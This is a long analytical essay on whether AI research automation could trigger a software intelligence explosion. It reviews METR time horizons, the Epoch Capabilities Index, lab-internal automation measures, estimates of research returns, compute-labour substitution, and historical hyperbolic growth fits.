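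The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. The growth rate would be distorted if METR had assigned stronger engineers to the harder tasks, because the times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the others.

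It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond tasks that a program can score. METR's November work included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR, but its staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

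In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data on real research tasks inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark horizons partly from another index, and that conversion could explain some of the gap. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but he also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

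### Whether every doubling is the same amount of progress

The time horizon is a ratio scale of task length, because time has a true zero and two hours is twice as long as one, but that doesn't make it a ratio scale of capability. Whether a rise from 1 to 2 hours is as much progress as a rise from 100 to 200 hours depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

In METR's curve with a shared b of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies a system's odds of success on every task by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The two doublings are equal by this measure, but only because the curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

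Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a line that could bend. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bent line also predicted success better than a straight one on tasks left out of the fitting. Outside that range the relationship was close to straight, but the tasks went up to only about 30 hours, so nobody yet knows whether it stays straight between 100 and 200 hours.

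The answer is different for a manager who wants to save supervision time. Suppose she divides a 400-hour project into pieces as long as the AI's horizon and spends 15 minutes checking each.

| Horizon | Pieces | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 400 | 100 hours |
| 2 hours | 200 | 50 hours |
| 100 hours | 4 | 1 hour |
| 200 hours | 2 | 30 minutes |

The first doubling saves her 50 hours and the second saves half an hour, a hundredth as much.

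Forecasting a growth explosion requires estimating how much each doubling of the time horizon adds to research. This depends on how many research tasks fall between the old horizon and the new one, so Tadepalli needs the distribution of task lengths to convert horizons into a share of automated tasks. A few very long tasks could matter a great deal if all other work has to wait for them. METR's method does not guarantee that the conversion elasticity η is constant from one doubling to the next.

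METR's chart may track ability on METR's tasks more closely than it tracks human time. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly from which tasks it completed. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved curve did. They also cite studies that found only a weak link between human time and difficulty in video understanding and across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

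### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, measures capability without reference to human time. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method gives each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k, and it chooses all these numbers together so that the following formula fits the known scores as well as possible:

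expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Systems tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose all slopes are 1. On an easy benchmark, system X scores 50 percent and system Y scores 73 percent, which puts Y one unit above X. On a hard benchmark, Y scores 27 percent and system Z scores 50 percent, which puts Z one unit above Y. Z is then two units above X, although they were never tested on the same benchmark, and the formula predicts that X would score 12 percent on the hard one. Linking benchmarks lets the scale continue after AI systems score near the maximum on the older ones.

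The formula uses only the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D), so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. A percentage growth rate of the index is therefore meaningless, as it is for Elo ratings. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every slope gives the same predicted scores.

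A statement such as "the index is rising twice as many points a year as before" still holds after these changes, because it compares two differences. But it requires each point to represent the same gain everywhere on the scale. Lewis compares this requirement to degrees Celsius, where each degree adds the same amount of heat. In a joined index, the equal spacing comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

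A forecaster could take the exponential of the index to get a quantity whose ratios have meaning, as with playing strength in chess. But the size of a point is arbitrary, so any power of that quantity is equally valid, and the forecaster cannot determine the difficulty parameter β from the index alone.

An alternative is pretraining loss, a system's error in predicting text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it omits gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. oaoage's Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against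 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Loss and the index rank these systems differently, so no formula can convert one into the other.

### Years of progress as a unit

Forecasters often translate progress into years to avoid unfamiliar scales, as Davidson and Houlden do with tenfold increases in effective compute in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They use 2020 to 2024 as the comparison period for software progress, and assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. They therefore count three years of total progress as six years of software progress in an explosion driven by software alone.

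How much progress counts as one year depends on the reference period. A thousandfold rise in effective compute is three years of progress if effective compute grew tenfold a year in that period, 4.3 years if it grew fivefold, and 2.3 years if it grew twentyfold.

METR's data show the same effect. The longest measured horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but if they are comparable, the horizon doubled 4.75 times in 20 months.

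| Reference period | Doubling time | Years of progress in those 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.7 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 |

Over the twenty months (1.7 years), progress was about 50 percent faster than normal by the first standard, normal by the second, and slow by the third.

The choice of period also affects the most widely discussed estimate of late 2026. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities, as measured by Anthropic's index, advanced about twice as fast in the year to October as in an earlier comparison period. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives that earlier period as the previous twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025 and reports an interval of 1.3 to 3 for the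 speedup.

Suppose the index rose by 4 points in seven months, by 15 in the next twelve and by 29 in the latest twelve. Progress in the latest year was then 1.9 times as fast as in the previous twelve months but 2.4 times as fast as in the previous nineteen. Converting small gains into time is just as sensitive to the pace assumed. At 29 points a year, a gap of 1.65 points between two systems is three weeks of progress, as dprkay (2026) calculates in *dprkay's Shortform* for two pairs of Anthropic models. At half that pace, it would be six weeks.

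Measuring progress against a reference period that moves forward can hide an explosion. If the pace doubled every year, a comparison with the previous year would always show a twofold increase, even though progress after three years would be eight times as fast as at the start. Anthropic's safety policy uses a more stable standard. According to Cotra, its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.

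Forecasts measured in years of progress may also define a year differently. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher is about six years of progress, at the recent rate, beyond the first AI that can automate AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 19 years for just the last part of roughly the same advance. Davidson and Houlden's years include growth in computing power, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's do not. Converting the six years of total progress into twelve years of software progress reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it, so the forecasts also disagree about how much progress is needed.

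Davidson and Houlden illustrate what six such years might mean with a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt about how compute translates into research ability. He thinks a million-fold rise in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. If he is right, a company with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers working at 30 times human speed would end up with 30 million superintelligent ones working at 120 times human speed.

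### Measures from inside the laboratories

AI companies can observe the automation of research directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this research and development that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

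Although the automated share rose 26-fold, from 1 to 26 percent, the share left to people fell only from 99 to 74 percent. If the mix of work stayed the same and the automated part took no staff time, the staff could do 99/74, or about 1.34, times as much work. The same 25-point rise has a much larger effect when the automated share is already high. Going from 74 to 99 percent would cut the human share from 26 to 1 percent and allow the staff to do 26 times as much.

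Even 1.34 could be too high. Suppose people do 100 hours' worth of research as before, and AI adds 35 hours' worth of experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. AI's share is again 26 percent, but if the added experiments are only a tenth as valuable as the other research, research output rises by 3.5 percent. The 1.34 figure could also be too low, because the share leaves out AI's help on tasks that people supervise closely.

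OpenAI publishes a wider set of measures. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

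A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), separates inputs, such as the use of AI agents compared with labour costs, from outputs, such as lines of code changed, experiments and OpenAI's own capabilities index. Of these outputs, only the index measures whether the resulting AI is better, since a company can run twice as many experiments and learn little from the extra ones.

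Success rates in the November data also differ widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for running AI models. If a company's work were split equally between these last two kinds of task, the agents would complete 52 percent of it. If nine tasks in ten were checks, they would complete 74 percent. The overall share can therefore rise because the mix of tasks has changed, even if the agents have not improved.

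Estimating the speed of progress requires a model of how labour contributes to it. Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that overall progress roughly doubled:

1. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and through better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must have sped up by more than a factor of two. For example, if each source used to supply half of the growth, methods must now improve three times as fast.
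2. Better methods require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and research effort is the square root of their product, then tripling effort with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra estimates a labour increase of 4 to 9 times, allowing for uncertainty in the first step, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easier improvements have already been made. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra's calculation implicitly sets the duplication parameter λ to 1. With a λ of 0.5, a threefold speed-up in methods would need nine times the effort and 81 times the labour.

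A 26 percent share of autonomous work could by itself explain only a small part of such an increase. The rest would have to come from AI's help with supervised work, from further automation between August and October, or from something other than automation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the faster progress came from reinforcement learning, which made AI easier to improve for a given amount of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version. The report states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

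Of Anthropic's three measures, the allocation of computing power is the least conspicuous but may be the most useful for estimating the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues explain that such estimates require data on how companies divide research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Unlike the share of work done by AI, figures on the allocation of computing power would supply part of that breakdown.

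## Estimates of whether AI research can feed on itself

To try to predict whether automated AI research would speed up or fade, forecasters estimate the returns to research effort, r, from the history of AI software. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, on both sides of the threshold of 1 between the two outcomes. Counting research effort differently can move an estimate across that threshold, and the most important choice is how to treat the computing power researchers use for experiments.

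### Output growth divided by input growth

Tadepalli estimates r by the simplest method, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. With continuous yearly rates of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff at leading AI companies, r is 1.07. At that value, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI software about 2.1 times as efficient.

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

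In 2025 Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r for three fields of AI by counting the papers published in each. They made a separate estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power.

| Source | Software output | Research input | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, overall | Efficiency in several fields | Researchers | | 1–4 |
| Forethought, citing Epoch AI | Training efficiency, image recognition | Researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
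| Davidson and Houlden | Efficiency, image recognition | Researchers | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Efficiency of a chess program | Work on the program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency, language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency, image recognition | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Efficiency, reinforcement learning | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
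| Ho and Whitfill, laboratory version | Training efficiency, language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | |
| Tadepalli | Mainly efficiency of running models | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The chess estimate is based on the best data and is the lowest in the table. Chess programmers measure their programs' strength repeatedly, whereas Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each field and had to assume steady progress. But a chess program has little in common with a language model. For that reason, Forethought gives less weight to the chess estimate and to Epoch AI's estimates of 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

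Estimates based on a single growth rate often put the duplication parameter λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call these values unrealistic but hope the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either parameter alone.

Most of the estimates also use training efficiency, for which nobody has measured the conversion elasticity η. Forethought avoids this problem by defining a doubling as any improvement that adds as much research effort as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition sets η to 1, but the data are not measured in those units.

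### The choice of research input

Ho and Whitfill took their paper counts from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. For language models, they counted papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. This count leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections used in the Transformer, which owe much to work on computer vision. Adding all vision papers would not solve the problem, because many of them are unrelated to language models.

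Counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out even more, because the company builds on academic research it did not fund. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth rate of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill also say that ideas from outside the big companies may not work at the scale of the largest training runs, which is a reason to leave academic research out.

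Tadepalli lists several growth rates that a forecaster could use for research effort. The last column of the next table shows his efficiency rate of 0.92 divided by each of them.

| Research input | Growth per year | Continuous rate | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 23% | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Software researchers, as implied by Davidson and colleagues' model | 110% | 0.74 | 1.2 |
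| OpenAI's staff | 134% | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| Staff at AI laboratories | 140% | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| OpenAI's staff and experimental computing power combined | 216% | 1.15 | 0.8 |

r ranges from 0.8 to 4.4, even though the software is the same in every row. The company figures also include all employees, not just researchers. If sales and support staff have grown faster than research staff, the figures overstate the growth in research effort and understate r.

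### Holding computing power fixed

AI research needs computers to run experiments as well as people to design them. Ho and Whitfill's laboratory version includes both, using figures for OpenAI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

1. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, and its staff at 0.85.
2. As in growth accounting, each input is weighted by its share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which gives computing a share of 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company, raises it to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill use 67 percent.
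3. Research effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year.
4. The training efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

This r describes a period in which staff and computing power both grew. In a software intelligence explosion, only the number of AI researchers grows. If the formula for research effort is

R = K^0.67 · L^0.33

where K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, then doubling L alone raises R by only 26 percent. The condition for an explosion becomes

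(1 − 0.67) · λ/β > 1

The correction cuts r to a third, from 0.96 to 0.32. Ho and Whitfill also apply it to their paper-based estimates, which fall from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition. Of their three intervals, only the one for language models still reaches 1, with an upper bound of 1.07.

Better figures for OpenAI's budget would be unlikely to reverse this result. The corrected r is 0.40 with a computing share of 59 percent and 0.23 with a share of 75 percent, and it exceeds 1 only if the share is below 16 percent. Faster software progress could more easily raise r above 1. At a share of 67 percent, training efficiency would have to improve about 31-fold a year instead of threefold, which is within the 2- to 50-fold range in Epoch AI's newsletter.

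### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The factor of three depends on the formula for R, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour is exactly 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the condition for an explosion at other values of this elasticity, with computing power fixed.

| Elasticity between computing power and labour | Condition for an explosion |
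|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's share is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative |

Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that a fixed human team would eventually produce an explosion, as a negative β would imply. An elasticity below 1 would therefore largely rule out an explosion from software alone.

They estimated the elasticity from how four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, changed their mix of inputs as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. If pay doubled relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of 2.58 would use six times as much computing power per employee, while a company with an elasticity of zero would not change its mix.

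Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace computing power. But the experiments needed to improve training runs might grow as the runs do. They therefore made a second estimate, replacing computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. This elasticity was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

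The estimates differ because computing became cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive as the largest training runs grew rapidly. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. This suggests that computing can replace staff if the relevant price is that of chips, but that staff cannot do without computing if the relevant price is that of a near-frontier experiment.

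Whitfill and Wu give a statistical reason to doubt the baseline. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the elasticity, but doing so changes it enormously. The second estimate, which accounts for that size, also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power, from 2024, and assumed that every company had always used a third as much for research as for training. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data. Both estimates also come from only 27 yearly observations and rely on market prices, although AI companies often get computing power through partnerships and pay staff partly in shares.

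The field's history is evidence against a very low elasticity in the baseline version. Computing power per researcher has risen by several orders of magnitude since 2012. If computing power and researchers could barely replace each other, companies would have run short of researchers long ago, and extra chips would be nearly worthless to them. This argument doesn't apply to the version with near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments per researcher has changed far less.

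Better software could also relieve the shortage of experiments. Forethought notes that new algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β, whatever the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu's second version rules this out, because in it better algorithms improve the experiments and the largest training run in the same proportion. A company could get around that by spending a while training systems of the same capability with less and less compute instead of building bigger ones. It would also help if AI researchers learned to draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments.

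An elasticity slightly below 1 would still allow a large temporary acceleration. If computing power and labour start with equal weight, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 5 at 0.7, by 16 at 0.8 and by 512 at 0.9. Existing data are too poor to distinguish between these cases. Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment that could help, which would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each researcher improves the software.

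### Cheaper AI researchers and more tasks for them

Tadepalli's model treats AI progress as two quantities instead of one. Efficiency is the research work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. He finds that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

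When the technology level rises by 1 percent, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

Greater efficiency alone is not enough because the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, however many AI researchers a company can run. Greater capability alone is not enough either, because the company's chips limit how many AI researchers it can run. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. If AI learns to do nearly every task, the company can deploy its researchers better, but their total effort cannot exceed that of 10,000 people. To go beyond that with the same chips, the company has to run each AI researcher on less computing power.

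The efficiency returns are the 1.07 from the table of estimates. To calculate the capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to infer how fast the share of human-only work is shrinking.

1. He assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
2. He weights tasks by the time they take. Among the 96 METR tasks with measured human times, those longer than eight hours account for 37 percent of the hours.
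3. He fits a curve to the longest tasks, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the time horizon then automates 60 percent of the remaining human work.
4. Time horizons have grown at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that to software and the rest to computing power, so the human-only share shrinks at 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or 1.16 a year, from software alone.
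5. With σ at 0.61 and research effort growing at 0.86, the required rate is 0.39 × 0.86, or 0.34. Dividing 1.16 by this gives capability returns of about 3.45.

The exponent of 1.31 is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli included tasks down to one hour, the exponent fell to 0.52, and data on real software projects gave 1.87. Doubling the time horizon would automate 30 percent of the remaining work if the exponent is 0.52 and 73 percent if it is 1.87. With an exponent of 0.52, the capability returns stay above 1 if nothing else changes, but they fall to 0.54 if σ is also zero.

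Anthropic's own figures suggest slower automation than Tadepalli's curve, which implies that a system with a 12-hour time horizon, like the best ones of early 2026, could do 78 percent of research work. AI autonomously completed only 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. Some gap is to be expected because METR's time horizon requires success only half the time and its tasks are tidier than real research.

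Tadepalli's condition depends on the rate of change rather than the level, but the two measures also give different rates. The share of work that AI did not do autonomously fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months, a continuous rate of 0.70 a year, while the time horizons imply 2.53 before removing the effect of computing power. Using 0.70 in his formula reduces the capability returns from 3.45 to 0.96. Five months at one company is too short a record to rely on, and AI may be capable of work that staff have not yet handed over. Still, the capability condition looks less likely to be met than the central estimate implies. Anthropic has rated how far it has automated each of 378 kinds of research task. Those ratings would remove the need to use time horizons, but the company publishes only totals.

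### Forty-nine percent of draws

To see how uncertainty in his six inputs affects the result, Tadepalli gave each input a range and drew 200,000 random combinations from these ranges.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49 percent is the share of draws that led to an explosion when Tadepalli sampled from ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He warns that it "is not the probability" of an explosion, and he thinks data this noisy cannot support a precise probability even if the model is right.

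He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it has the lower returns in 80 percent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth.

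Efficiency matters largely because the underlying studies' estimates differ so much. A forecaster who trusted only one of the studies would hardly need the simulation. The highest of the four rates that Tadepalli averages is the price-based 1.17, which gives efficiency returns of 1.36 when divided by his growth rate for staff. The lowest is the 0.09 from retraining old designs, which gives returns of 0.10.

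The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments, so Ho and Whitfill's correction would also apply to it. The efficiency returns are 0.80 when experimental computing power is counted as an input, and fall to about 0.27 if that input is held fixed. Tadepalli describes his paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute rather than a full account of computing power.

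Two other omissions may cause the model to understate the likelihood of an explosion. The model treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as only a more efficient worker, so it leaves out much of the benefit of superhuman judgement. It also always leaves some share of tasks to people, so it never reaches full automation.

### Tenfold faster progress in 17 months

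Chan and colleagues assume full automation from the start and ask how quickly progress would then accelerate. They use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and set η to 1.

1. The growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
2. Each doubling takes 1/1.31, or 76 percent, as long as the one before.
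3. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings.
4. Software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling.
5. They round up to nine doublings, which take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

The date depends on the difference between λ and β, which is much harder to estimate from the data than their ratio. The next table keeps the ratio at 1.39 and lowers λ to more realistic values.

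| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 87% | 32 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

The starting pace matters just as much. Chan and colleagues start from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, but full automation would add a huge number of researchers, which Forethought guesses might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the growth rate would rise tenfold in about four months under Chan and colleagues' parameters.

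With Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed computing power, the same parameters give the opposite forecast. The correction reduces λ by two-thirds, to 0.47, which is below the β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 46 percent longer than the last. Chan and colleagues leave the correction out of their calculation for simplicity and call the evidence on computing power mixed.

They also say that the estimates of r may be off in either direction. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so they may count gains made possible by larger training runs as software progress, which would make r too high. But most leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, which would make it too low.

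Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what A should be. In principle it should cover both cheaper operation and new abilities, but they write that it is "currently unclear" how much of one is worth how much of the other. Real progress involves both, and no existing estimate of r combines them.

### Feedback through hardware and the economy

Holding computing power fixed isolates the effect of software, but in practice AI companies keep buying chips. Ho and Whitfill's laboratory figures can be used to estimate the effect of automation in that case. Suppose AI does all the research, computing power keeps growing at 1.3 a year, and the number of AI researchers rises with both computing power and software efficiency. Research effort then grows at 1.3 plus a third of the growth rate of software. With an r of 0.96, software growth settles at about 1.8 a year, a sixfold annual improvement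 compared with the recent threefold. Software progress would be about two thirds faster but would not keep accelerating unless computing power did too.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model how AI research might feed on itself through both software and hardware. In their model, AI also does hardware research, and better chips let companies run more AI researchers of every kind. Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can therefore sustain one together. For example, if both fields have an r of 0.6, each doubling of cumulative research in a field multiplies its efficiency by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency times hardware efficiency, a doubling in both fields supports 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as many researchers. Because the number of researchers more than doubles, the next doubling of cumulative research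 takes less time. Progress accelerates in this case because the two values of r sum to 1.2, which is greater than 1.

The third loop is economy-wide: higher output pays for more research and more computers. Together, the three loops explain why Davidson and colleagues' simulation needs only 5 percent automation outside software research to reach a singularity. According to Chan and colleagues, the model also shows that fast enough automation of software and hardware research can in principle set off an explosion even while some tasks remain hard to automate. No one knows how many such tasks AI research includes or how much they would slow it.

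The wider loops are slower than the software loop. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but a better chip needs a factory, and changing chip production often takes years. An r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it makes an explosion within a few months much less likely.

### Figures that only AI companies have

*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, sets a threshold similar to Tadepalli's, which is that AI progress has to keep accelerating without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Tadepalli infers returns from historical trends using a detailed model of research tasks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues instead want to measure directly how much progress responds to each input, which requires fewer assumptions but needs data from inside AI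 companies.

In particular, they need the split of research spending between human staff, experiments and AI researchers. A budget that lists only salaries and computing can be badly misleading once AI does much of the research. Suppose a company spends $25 million on staff, $25 million on running AI researchers and $50 million on experiments, and that r is 2.5 before adjusting for fixed computing power. If an outsider treats all $75 million of computing as experimental, labour's share is 25 percent and the adjusted r is 0.63. If the outsider knows that a third of the computing budget pays for AI labour, labour's share is 50 percent and the adjusted r is 1.25.

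Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures. They write, citing Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, that automating AI research has not yet raised productivity enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

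## Can the data tell an explosion from steady growth

If AI progress sped up next year, forecasters would disagree about why. AI companies might have bought more chips and hired more people, in which case the pace should level off when their spending does. A new method might have raised the growth rate to a higher but steady level. Or advances in AI might have begun to speed up AI research itself, so that the pace would keep rising even if staff and hardware stayed fixed. To distinguish these cases, a forecaster needs to know how the growth rate changes as the technology level A rises, after allowing for growth in outside inputs.

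METR (2026) warns that such evidence arrives late, because a speed-up can be seen only once a finished model has the new capabilities. Working out how much of the speed-up AI caused also requires estimates of how much human researchers and training computation contributed.

### Fitting hyperbolas to history

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer looked for self-feeding growth in a much longer series, population over the past million years. According to Ord's summary, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population, which produces hyperbolic growth. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, which lead to better technology, which feeds more people.

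Under that rule, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. World population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, so the rule predicts about 140 years for the growth from 1.6 to 3.2 billion, three doublings later. That doubling took only 60 years, so the next should have taken 30, but it took about 40 because the population growth rate had peaked in the late 1960s.

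A hyperbola can look accurate long after it has stopped describing the process behind the data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to population data and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion. For 1990 their curve gives 5.0 billion people, slightly below the actual 5.3 billion, but it implies growth of 2.7 percent a year, when actual growth was about 1.7 percent. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the failure years earlier than comparing levels.

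David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) added randomness to the equation and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model's projections, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, which Roodman did not treat as a literal forecast. Output grew faster during the Industrial Revolution than the model predicted, and more slowly in recent decades.

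The early data are weak. The researcher Ben Garfinkel objected in 2020 that population figures for ancient times are little better than guesses. Estimates of ancient output don't provide an independent check, because historians largely derive them from the same figures by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Garfinkel also thought a few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, could explain the record as well as continuous acceleration. Even forecasters who accept the acceleration disagree about its form. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the long-run data showed doubly exponential growth, which never becomes infinite at a finite date.

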